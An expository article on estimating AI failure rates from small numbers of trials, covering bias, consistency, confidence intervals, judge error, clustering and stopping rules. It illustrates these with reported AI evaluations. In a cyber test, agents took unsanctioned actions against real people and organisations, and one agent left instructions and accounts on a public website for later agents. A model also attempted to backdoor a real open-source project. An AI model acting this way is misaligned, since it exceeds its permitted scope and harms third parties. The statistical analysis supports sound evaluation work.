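# Unbiased and consistent estimators of failure rates when trials are few

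## Failure rates, trials, and what unbiased and consistent mean

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. People who test AI systems use one when they run a system repeatedly and report the fraction of runs that failed as its failure rate. Textbooks often recommend estimators that are unbiased and consistent. An unbiased estimator is right on average, meaning that if evaluators could repeat the whole evaluation indefinitely, the mean of their estimates would equal the true value. A consistent estimator gets closer to the true value as data accumulate. The distinction seldom matters much with many thousands of runs, but with twenty it can change the reported failure rate.

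Twenty trials is a realistic number. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser and a command line, can take a long time over one task. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes an agent that spent 34 hours on one line of attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two simulated networks. The model got through one network in six of its ten attempts and the other in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Human grading adds to the cost. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of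 about $2 million. They also note that specialised tests now tend to hold tens to hundreds of examples per task.

### What counts as one trial

Estimating a rate requires first defining what it measures. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why this definition matters. AISI had set agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with seven models on two networks, leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

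Of the 122 runs, 10 contained at least one unsanctioned action, and there were 19 such actions in total. Only the first count gives a failure rate in the ordinary sense, 10/122, or 8%. Because a run can contain several unsanctioned actions, 19/122 (16%) is an average number of actions per run, and it could exceed one. AISI also traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not separate events. If the run is the trial, and a failure is a run with at least one unsanctioned action, the evidence is 10 failures in 122 trials, however many actions each failed run contained.

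Even the 8% depends on the mix of models that AISI happened to test. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, accounted for 43 of the runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of them, or 21%, included unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, about 3%, and the other five models had none in the remaining 44. The gap between 21% and 3% may not reflect a difference between the two models because, as The Hacker News pointed out, AISI did not establish that it had tested them under matching conditions. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. The 21% therefore describes Mythos 5 under that particular mix of good and faulty prompts.

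The measured failure rate also depends on where a run starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed a transcript from one chosen point, and Mythos 5 launched the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays. That figure does not contradict the 21% figure, because each replay started deep inside a run that had already gone wrong, and the event Anthropic counted was one specific attack.

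A trial is one run of the system, scored as failure or no failure. The failure rate p is the probability that a trial ends in failure when the inputs come from a stated distribution. If the inputs come from a stated attacker or attack procedure, p is an adversarial failure rate.

### Definitions

The outcomes of n trials are X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, where each is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Their sum, K, is the number of failures. Unless stated otherwise, the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability p. The estimand, θ, is the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, which may be p itself or something computed from p. An estimator T is any rule that takes the outcomes and returns a number. The most familiar is the observed rate, K/n.

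Rates reported under the same name can have different estimands. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined published attack success rates, the usual term for the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a model to comply. One study had reported 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model. It had sampled one response per request for the rival but 392 for its own method, counting a success if the most promising of the 392 complied. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed with probability 0.98. The two rates estimate different quantities, so more data would not make them comparable.

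With the estimand settled, the properties of an estimator follow. E stands for the average over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation.

- Bias is E[T] − θ. The estimator is unbiased if this is zero for every possible value of p.
- Variance is E[(T − E[T])²], the scatter of the estimates around their own average.
- Mean squared error is E[(T − θ)²], the scatter around the truth. It equals variance plus squared bias.
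- T is consistent if, for any margin ε > 0 and any value of p, the probability that T misses θ by more than ε goes to zero as n grows.

The definition of unbiased needs the phrase "for every possible value of p". Without it, always reporting 5% would count as an unbiased estimator when the true rate is 5%, even though it is a poor estimator.

Bias also depends on the estimand, so it matters how trials are scored. In many evaluations a second model judges which responses are failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true failure rate is p, and the judge flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of harmless responses, the expected observed rate is TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p). In their example two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected observed rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The problem is worse when failures are rare. With a true rate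 of 1%, a judge that flags 90% of failures and 5% of harmless responses gives an expected observed rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. More trials do not help, because the observed rate is an unbiased and consistent estimator of how often the judge flags a response, and so it converges to 5.85% too.

### Two extreme rules

The two properties are easy to confuse because the observed rate has both. It is unbiased because each Xᵢ has mean p, so their average does too. Its variance, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks to zero as n grows, and an unbiased estimator whose variance shrinks to zero is consistent. Two deliberately artificial rules show how the properties differ.

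Under the first-trial rule, the evaluator runs n trials and reports the outcome of the first: 100% if it failed and 0% if it did not. The average of this report over repeated evaluations is exactly p, so the rule is unbiased at every n. It never converges. With p = 0.1 the report is always off by either 0.1 or 0.9, after ten trials or ten million. (Averaging the same rule over all the trials gives back the observed rate, and there is a stopping design, discussed later, in which the first-trial rule is the only unbiased one.)

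Under the million-trial rule, the evaluator reports zero until a million trials are complete, and the observed rate from then on. The reports before the millionth trial contain no information about the failure rate, but the rule is still consistent because consistency depends only on how an estimator behaves as n grows without limit.

The following values are for an evaluation with 20 trials.

| Rule | Unbiased | Consistent | Mean squared error, p = 0.10 | Mean squared error, p = 0.01 |
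|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial rule | yes | no | 0.0900 | 0.0099 |
| Million-trial rule | no | yes | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Observed rate | yes | yes | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |

The last column shows that when failures are rare, reporting zero without looking at the data has a smaller mean squared error than the observed rate. This happens whenever p is below 1/(n + 1), which is about 4.8% for 20 trials. Mean squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, and an estimate of zero is always close to a small true rate. This is a problem for someone deciding whether a system is safe to release, so a low mean squared error isn't enough for an evaluator either.

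### A single small evaluation

An estimator of a failure rate is unbiased if its average over hypothetical repetitions of the evaluation equals the true rate. Suppose a system with a true failure rate of 5% is given 20 independent trials. The observed rate is unbiased, but it will be zero in 36% of such evaluations (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and 15% or more, at least three times the true rate, in about 8%. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but an evaluator with only one result can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is too low, too high or about right.

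A consistent estimator converges to the true failure rate as the number of trials grows without limit, but the definition doesn't require any particular speed. An estimator that needed a billion trials to get close could still be consistent. The number of trials needed depends on the variance, which for the observed failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. For the same 5% system, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,800 trials before the observed rate falls within one percentage point of the truth 95% of the time.

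Error bars are the natural remedy, but the common formula for them also relies on consistency. It estimates the standard error of the observed rate by putting K/n into √(p(1 − p)/n), which is justified because the estimated variance converges to the true one as n grows. With no failures in 20 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The system with a 5% failure rate would produce this result in more than a third of evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 examples. Even with 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so very rare failures, where zero-width intervals are most common, contributed little to that figure. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that performed well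 at small sample sizes, the Wilson score interval and a simple Bayesian interval.

### What has to grow

"As the data accumulate" is ambiguous because an evaluation can gain data in more than one way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. On that view, the evaluator chooses both the number of test cases and the number of runs on each.

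Suppose a system always fails on one test case in ten and never fails on the rest, so its failure rate over the whole population of cases is 10%. An evaluator who draws 10 cases and runs each 100 times has 1,000 trials, but the observed rate equals the share of bad cases among the ten. That share is zero with probability 0.35, and further runs on the same cases will never change it. An evaluator who draws 1,000 cases and runs each once also has 1,000 trials, but the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.9 percentage points instead of 9.5. Both estimates are unbiased. The observed rate is consistent for the population rate if the number of cases grows. If only the number of runs grows, it converges to the rate on the cases already chosen. AISI's 122 runs took place on two networks, so extra runs on them would have given more precise estimates only for those two networks.

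The same question comes up with attacks. An automated search for a prompt that breaks a system ends with one prompt. Running that prompt a thousand more times estimates the system's failure rate on it precisely, but the evaluator has to repeat the search to learn how well the search procedure does on average.

Adding trials also helps less if they influence one another. In the AISI incident, one agent left instructions and accounts on a public website, and AISI found that later agents used them. In the extreme case, the first run determines the outcome of all the others, so every Xᵢ equals X₁ and the observed rate is the same as the first-trial rule, which is unbiased but not consistent. With weaker dependence, such as a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of runs, 43 runs would carry about as much information on the failure rate as 8 independent ones, and the variance would level off above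 zero however many runs were added. Nobody has published the correlation for the AISI runs, so the 0.1 is only an illustration, but the 21% for Mythos 5 should probably have wider error bars than 43 independent trials would give it.

### Transformations

Evaluators often want a quantity computed from p, and the obvious method, called the plug-in estimator, is to put the observed rate into the formula. This preserves consistency when the formula is a function g that is continuous at p. By the continuous mapping theorem, if T converges to p, then g(T) converges to g(p). Intuitively, a continuous function sends nearby inputs to nearby outputs.

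Unbiasedness survives if g is a straight line. The expected number of failures in 1,000 uses is 1000p, and 1000·K/n is unbiased for it. Curved functions generally break it. Take p², the chance that two independent runs both fail. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the plug-in estimate (K/n)² averages

p² + p(1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.1 and ten trials this comes to 0.019, almost double the true 0.010. With a thousand trials it is 0.01009, and the bias hardly matters. By Jensen's inequality, plug-in estimates are too high on average for functions that bend upwards, like p², and too low for functions that bend downwards.

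The plug-in estimator can be inconsistent when the estimand is not a continuous function of p. Suppose a developer withholds a system if p exceeds 5%, and the estimand is whether p exceeds 5%. This function jumps at 5%. If a system's true rate is exactly 5%, the observed rate exceeds 5% in about half of all evaluations, even very large ones, so the plug-in answer does not converge as the number of trials grows.

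Some quantities have no unbiased estimator when the number of trials is fixed. One example is 1/p, the average number of runs until the first failure. As p approaches zero, 1/p grows without limit, but the average of any estimator that always returns a finite number stays bounded, so no such estimator can be unbiased. The plug-in estimate n/K, with any finite value substituted when K is zero, is still consistent for every p above zero.

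## A fixed number of trials

In the simplest evaluation, the evaluator chooses the number of trials, n, in advance and runs all of them. The observed failure rate, K/n, is then both unbiased and consistent, and no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance at any value of p. The proof of this minimum-variance property starts from the first-trial rule, which uses only the first trial.

### Averaging over the order of the trials

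Suppose one of three trials fails. The failure is equally likely to have come first, second or third. The first-trial rule gives an estimate of 1 if it came first and 0 otherwise, so the rule's average over the three orders is 1/3, which is the observed rate. More generally, if K of n trials fail, a fraction K/n of the possible orderings begin with a failure, so the rule's average over the orderings is K/n.

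The averaging throws away nothing useful. Any particular sequence with K failures has probability p^K(1 − p)^(n−K), so once the evaluator knows K, every ordering is equally likely whatever p is. Statisticians express this by calling K a sufficient statistic for p. The Rao–Blackwell theorem applies the same averaging to any unbiased estimator T. Its average given a sufficient statistic, E[T | K], is also unbiased, and its variance is no larger, because

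Var(T) = Var(E[T | K]) + E[Var(T | K)],

and the last term, the scatter that comes from the order alone, cannot be negative. With 20 trials and p = 0.1, the first-trial rule has a variance of 0.09. The order of the trials accounts for 0.0855 of that, which leaves 0.0045 for the observed rate.

Some other starting rule might still lead to something better than K/n. The Lehmann–Scheffé theorem excludes this if the sufficient statistic is complete, meaning that the only function of it that averages zero at every p is zero itself. To check this for K, suppose that g(K) averages zero at every p:

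Σ g(k) · C(n, k) · p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0, with the sum running over k = 0, 1, …, n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of orderings with k failures. Dividing by (1 − p)^n turns the left side into a polynomial in p/(1 − p). A polynomial that is zero over an interval has only zero coefficients, so every g(k) is zero. The difference between any two unbiased estimators computed from K is a function of this kind, so K/n is the only one. An unbiased estimator that also uses the order of the trials cannot have a lower variance than K/n.

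The plug-in estimator of p², the chance that two independent runs both fail, is too high on average, and the same method removes this bias. The product X₁X₂ is unbiased for p², and averaging it over all orderings of the trials gives K(K − 1)/(n(n − 1)). With two failures in ten trials, this estimate is 0.022, while the plug-in estimate is 0.040.

### Smoothed estimates

Both theorems compare unbiased estimators only with each other. A biased estimator can have a smaller mean squared error, and the usual candidate is the smoothed estimate (K + 1)/(n + 2), which is the observed rate after adding two imaginary trials, one of which failed. If an evaluator considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible before the trials, the smoothed estimate is the mean of the distribution that describes p after them. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend comes from the same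 distribution. The smoothed estimate is consistent because the effect of the two imaginary trials shrinks toward zero as the number of real trials grows.

Its bias is (1 − 2p)/(n + 2), and its mean squared error is

[np(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²] / (n + 2)².

For 20 trials the two estimators compare as follows.

| True rate p | Average smoothed estimate | Mean squared error, smoothed | Mean squared error, observed rate |
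|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.0024 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.0036 | 0.0024 |
| 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.0074 | 0.0080 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.0103 | 0.0125 |

The ranking reverses because the imaginary trials pull every estimate towards 50%. This always reduces the variance, by about 17% with 20 trials. If the true rate is 50%, it adds no bias. If the true rate is 5%, the smoothed estimate averages 9.1%, and the squared bias (0.0017) is four times the reduction in variance (0.0004). The smoothed and unsmoothed estimates have equal mean squared error at a true rate of about 14%, which hardly changes with n. Most failure rates at which a developer would consider releasing a system are below 14%.

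An evaluator who expects failures to be rare could pull the estimate towards a lower number instead. Adding two imaginary trials with a tenth of a failure between them gives (K + 0.1)/(n + 2), which pulls the estimate towards 5%. With 20 trials, its mean squared error is below that of the observed rate for every p between about 0.2% and 56%. But it is too low on average whenever the true rate exceeds 5%, and after 20 trials with no failures it is only 0.45%. An evaluator for whom underestimates are worse than overestimates might therefore prefer the cruder (K + 1)/(n + 2). Bowyer and colleagues keep the uniform starting assumption because a more specific one is hard to justify and can introduce its own biases.

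### No failures in 20 trials

When 20 trials produce no failure, which happens 36% of the time at a true rate of 5%, the observed rate is 0 and the smoothed estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. To find out which failure rates the result makes implausible, the evaluator needs an upper confidence bound. The probability of no failures in 20 trials is (1 − p)^20, which falls as p rises, and the 95% bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

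(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A system with a failure rate above 13.9% would produce a clean result in fewer than one evaluation in 20. The 95% describes how often the method works over repeated evaluations, not the probability that this system's rate is below 13.9%. A Bayesian who started from the uniform assumption could state such a probability, and would put the 95% point at 13.3%. As an estimator of p, the bound is biased upwards by design but consistent, because it approaches the true rate as n grows.

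Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. For 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 13.9%. For 100 trials both give about 3%. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* cites this as a reason to prefer a formula of this kind in small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the bound for 20 trials without a failure is 20.6%. Getting the 95% bound down to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and getting it down to 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

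Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much more likely a clean result is from a safer system than from a riskier one. Twenty clean trials are about three times as likely from a system that fails 5% of the time as from one that fails 10% of the time. For failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, the factor is only 1.1, so the result hardly distinguishes the two systems. In Kaur's example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, a clean result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

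An evaluator who tests a system by attacking it can sometimes learn more from a better attack than from more trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack procedure breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so a failed attempt is nine times as likely if the system is safe. A procedure that breaks both kinds of system 90% of the time succeeds just as often against unsafe systems, but its failures give no evidence about which kind the evaluator is testing. These rates are invented, and an evaluator would seldom know the real ones, because measuring them requires systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

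### Intervals for small counts

AISI's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview produced small but nonzero failure counts. A failure here is a completed network takeover, the outcome defenders want to avoid. One of the simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model did so in 6 of 10.

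The standard exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, extends the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound to any number of failures. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) defines the lower limit as the failure rate that gives a 2.5% chance of at least as many failures as were observed, and the upper limit as the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that many. The limits are about 7% and 65% for 3 failures in 10 trials, and about 26% and 88% for 6 in 10.

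The newer checkpoint took over the network twice as often, but the difference could easily be chance. If nine takeovers fell at random among the 20 attempts, one checkpoint would lead the other by three or more in 37% of cases. The newer checkpoint also completed the second network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one never did, and this gave AISI another reason to call the newer one stronger. Estimating a 30% rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 80 attempts. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

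Other methods give somewhat different 95% intervals for the same counts.

| Method | 0 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 17% | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16% | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Bayesian, uniform start | 0.1% to 16% | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% |

The Wilson interval contains every value of p within 1.96 standard errors of K/n, where the standard error is computed at that p instead of at the observed rate. This avoids the zero width of the normal formula. The interval's centre is (K + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), a smoothed estimate that adds roughly four imaginary trials.

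Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly redrawing data at random from the observed trials, share the weakness of the normal formula. Redrawing from 20 successes can only produce 20 successes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found bootstrap intervals overconfident almost everywhere. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail data, as do Bowyer and colleagues and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). They disagree about how small a sample can be. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes Wilson's coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, as close to 95% with as few as three runs. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics below 15 items, which would exclude both AISI results.

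Part of the case for Wilson is that exact intervals are wider than they need to be. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the exact interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is, and usually in more. Wilson comes close to 95% on average over many possible rates, but can fall well short at particular ones. For a system that fails 0.8% of the time, a Wilson interval from 20 trials contains the true rate in only 85% of evaluations, because a single failure produces an interval that starts at 0.9%. The exact interval contains it in 99%. Wilson's misses here are mostly overestimates, so an evaluator worried about missing danger loses little by using it, but one who has promised 95% coverage at every possible rate needs the exact interval.

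### When the judge makes mistakes

These intervals all assume that each trial is scored correctly. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also flags 1% of harmless responses, and the true failure rate is 0.1%. The observed rate then averages about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. With 20 trials the problem is hard to see, because the judge flags nothing in about 80% of such evaluations. With 10,000 trials the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.3% and excludes the true rate.

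*Noisy but Valid* (2026) handles this by adjusting the threshold. If a developer requires a failure rate below 0.1%, this judge must flag less than 1.099% of the system's outputs. It would flag 1% even if the system never failed, so the flagged rates of acceptable systems span only 0.099 percentage points.

The other approach is to correct the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for failure rates:

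corrected rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the evaluator knows both exactly, the correction is a linear function of the flagged rate and is unbiased for p. When p is zero, the corrected estimates must therefore average zero, but false alarms make them vary between evaluations, so some must be negative. In the example above, an evaluation of 20 trials with no flags gives a corrected rate of −1.0%. Replacing negative values with zero makes the report look sensible but biases the estimate upward.

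In practice the evaluator has to estimate TPR and FPR from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction is then generally no longer exactly unbiased, and that having the judge score more trials does not remove the error due to a limited number of human labels. In one of their examples, with a fairly noisy judge and unlimited trials, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labels. The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because its denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With few labels, the corrected rate can be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, and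 three of the four corrected rates were negative on one dataset where the judge's error rate depended on three labels.

The correction is especially unattractive when failures are rare. With 100 labelled harmless responses, the estimate of a 1% FPR has a standard error of one percentage point, ten times the failure rate the evaluator wants to measure. Labelling 100 random responses by hand and ignoring the judge would give about a third of that error. Having a person check only the responses that the judge flags, about 110 in 10,000, takes even less work and removes the false alarms.

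That check doesn't catch failures that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service-style transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of individual failures and raises no false alarms, 20 trials without a flag give an upper bound of 13.9% on the flagged rate but 70% on the true failure rate. Without human labels, the evaluator doesn't know what fraction of failures the judge catches. That fraction could be zero, so a judged rate of 0% gives no upper bound on the true rate.

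Judges can also disagree widely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) counted 144 successes in 150 cases for one attack when they searched responses for refusal phrases, and 4 in 150 when a language model judged them.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average score over all trials and adjusts it by the average difference between human and judge scores on a random subset. The recommended minimum is 15 human labels. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a subset of 15 contains no real failure 98.5% of the time, so this minimum suits problems where failures are much more common.

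### Trials clustered within a few test cases

The intervals above also assume n independent trials. Several runs on one test case tend to succeed or fail together, and so do several cases built from one template. If each case gets m trials and the correlation between trials on the same case is ρ, the variance of the observed rate is larger than p(1 − p)/n by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing n by it gives a rough effective number of trials. Suppose the 20 clean trials were five runs on each of four test cases. With no correlation the upper bound stays at 14%. With a correlation of 0.5 the 20 trials carry about as much information as 6.7 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 36%. If every run on a case gives the same result, the evaluator really has four trials and a bound of 53%.

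In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how clustering affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Clustering was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random.

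An evaluator can't always estimate the correlation from the evaluation itself. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these also gave intervals with the wrong coverage when data were scarce. Among the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Qiu tried resampling whole repositories. With two repositories, the resulting intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one, they never did, because resampling a single repository gives no variation between repositories. Qiu instead took the correlation, ρ, from earlier evaluations and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage for single-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%.

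The same data can give different bounds depending on which unit is counted as a trial. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a fault detector on a simulated system, running about 3.5 million episodes in all. With no faults present, the detector raised no false alarm on any of 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately at each level of demand gives 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%. Zhu and Chang based their safety claim on the 20 components because results for one component at different levels of demand are not independent.

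AI developers' reports do not always allow such a choice. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs on one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google's counted challenges, each attempted between 5 and 30 times. None of these counts can simply serve as n in the rule of three. When a developer reports 0% without a denominator, even the number of failures is uncertain, because one failure in 250 trials also rounds to 0%.

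## Testing until a failure appears

Red-teamers, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often have no fixed number of trials in mind. They keep trying until something works. If the first failure comes on trial N, the data are N − 1 passes followed by one failure, so N contains all the information there is. With independent trials and a constant failure rate p,

P(N = k) = p(1 − p)^(k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

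If testers stop at the first failure, on trial N, the observed failure rate is 1/N. This estimate is biased, although the observed rate is the best unbiased estimator when the number of trials is fixed. The only unbiased estimator under this stopping rule is the first-trial rule, which estimates the failure rate as 1 if the first trial fails and 0 otherwise.

### Why the first-trial rule is the only one

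Suppose T(N) is an unbiased estimator of p, and write q for 1 − p. Its average must equal p whatever p is:

Σ T(k) · p · q^(k−1) = p, with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Dividing both sides by p gives

T(1) + T(2)q + T(3)q² + … = 1, for every q between 0 and 1.

Both sides are power series in q, and the right side is the constant 1. Two power series that agree over an interval have the same coefficients, so T(1) = 1 and every other T(k) is 0. An evaluator using this estimator has to report a failure rate of zero whether the first failure comes on trial 2 or trial 2,000, even though the system has just failed.

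When testers stop at the first failure, the failure always comes last, so the trials have only one possible order. Averaging over orders improved the first-trial rule when the number of trials was fixed, but it cannot improve the rule here.

A limit on the number of trials doesn't help either. Suppose the testers give up after c trials, and let T₀ be their estimate if they have found nothing by then. Since p·q^(k−1) = q^(k−1) − q^k, the condition for unbiasedness becomes

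T(1)(1 − q) + T(2)(q − q²) + … + T(c)(q^(c−1) − q^c) + T₀q^c = 1 − q.

The constant terms give T(1) = 1. The terms in q give T(2) − T(1) = −1, so T(2) = 0. Each higher power of q makes the next estimate equal to the one before it, so every estimate after T(1) is zero, including T₀.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Unbiased estimator* uses the uncapped case as its example of an unbiased estimator that is unique but may be useless. The same problem restricts statistical software. The EnvStats function *egeom*, which analyses this kind of data, won't compute the minimum-variance unbiased estimate from a single search.

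### Comparison with 1/N

The observed rate, 1/N, has an average of (p/q)·ln(1/p). At p = 0.01 this is about 0.047, nearly five times the true rate. The observed rate also has a larger mean squared error than the first-trial rule.

| Rule, at p = 0.01 | Average report | Mean squared error | Within a factor of three of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial rule | 0.010 | 0.0099 | never |
| 1/N | 0.047 | 0.0152 | 67% of searches |
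| Always report zero | 0 | 0.0001 | never |

The last column shows whether the report lies between 0.33% and 3%, which is true of 1/N when the first failure comes between trials 34 and 300. Tests on simulated agents, described later, use the same criterion. An evaluator who wants to know whether failures happen once in a hundred uses or once in ten thousand would readily choose 1/N, even though the first-trial rule is unbiased and has a lower mean squared error.

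Both criteria mislead because they give so much weight to rare, very large estimates. One search in a hundred fails on its first trial. Both rules then give an estimate of 100%, and this outcome contributes 0.0098 to each mean squared error. Most of the remaining error of 1/N comes from searches that end on the second or third trial, for which it gives 50% and 33%. As with 20 planned trials, estimates of zero add very little to the squared error. The Encyclopedia's entry says that the first-trial rule is good when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. Near 0 that is true of the squared error, but an evaluator gains nothing from a rule that nearly always gives zero, whether failures occur once in a hundred trials or once in a million.

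Unbiasedness doesn't make individual estimates accurate either. When the true failure rate is 1%, about 99 of every 100 estimates from the first-trial rule are zero and one is 100%. They average 1%, but no single estimate is close to the true rate.

A weaker but more useful requirement is that an estimator be median-unbiased, meaning that it is too high as often as it is too low. For small p, 0.69/N very nearly meets this requirement, because half of all searches end by trial 0.69/p. It falls within a factor of three of the true rate about as often as 1/N does, without 1/N's tendency to be too high.

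The evaluator can also compute an upper confidence bound, which equals the bound for N − 1 trials without a failure. If the first failure comes on trial 69, the upper bound is 4.3% and the matching lower bound is 0.07%, so the result is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of almost 60.

### Several searches

Consistency doesn't apply to a single search, because an evaluator who stops at the first failure can't choose a larger N. A search that lasts 10,000 trials suggests that p is small, but it still contains only one failure. When p is small, the distribution of pN barely depends on p, so the proportional error of 1/N doesn't shrink as searches get longer. The evaluator has to run more searches to get an estimate that converges.

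Suppose m independent searches each end at their first failure and take S trials in total. The observed failure rate, m/S, is a consistent estimator of the true rate p, because S/m approaches 1/p as m grows, by the law of large numbers. But m/S is biased upward. For small p, its average is close to p·m/(m − 1), which is 25% too high with five searches and 5% too high with 21.

An unbiased estimator that uses all the searches exists once m is at least 2:

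(m − 1)/(S − 1).

The geneticist Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that (m − 1)/(S − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate when m searches, each ending at its first failure, take S trials in total. The reasoning about orders also shows this. When the searches are placed end to end, the last trial must be a failure, but the other m − 1 failures are equally likely to fall in any arrangement among the first S − 1 trials. A fraction (m − 1)/(S − 1) of these arrangements begin with a failure, so this is the average of the first-trial rule over all of them. If five searches take 500 trials, the observed rate is 1.00% and Haldane's estimate is 4/499, or 0.80%. His approximate variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points.

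The following values hold for small p.

| Searches, m | Average of m/S | Standard deviation of Haldane's estimate | Haldane's estimate within a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00p | grows relative to p as p shrinks | 76% |
| 3 | 1.50p | 1.00p | 91% |
| 5 | 1.25p | 0.58p | 98% |
| 10 | 1.11p | 0.35p | over 99% |
| 102 | 1.01p | 0.10p | over 99% |

With five searches, the unbiased estimator also has the smaller mean squared error, so the two properties no longer conflict as they did with a single search. Its root-mean-square error is 58% of p, compared with 76% for m/S.

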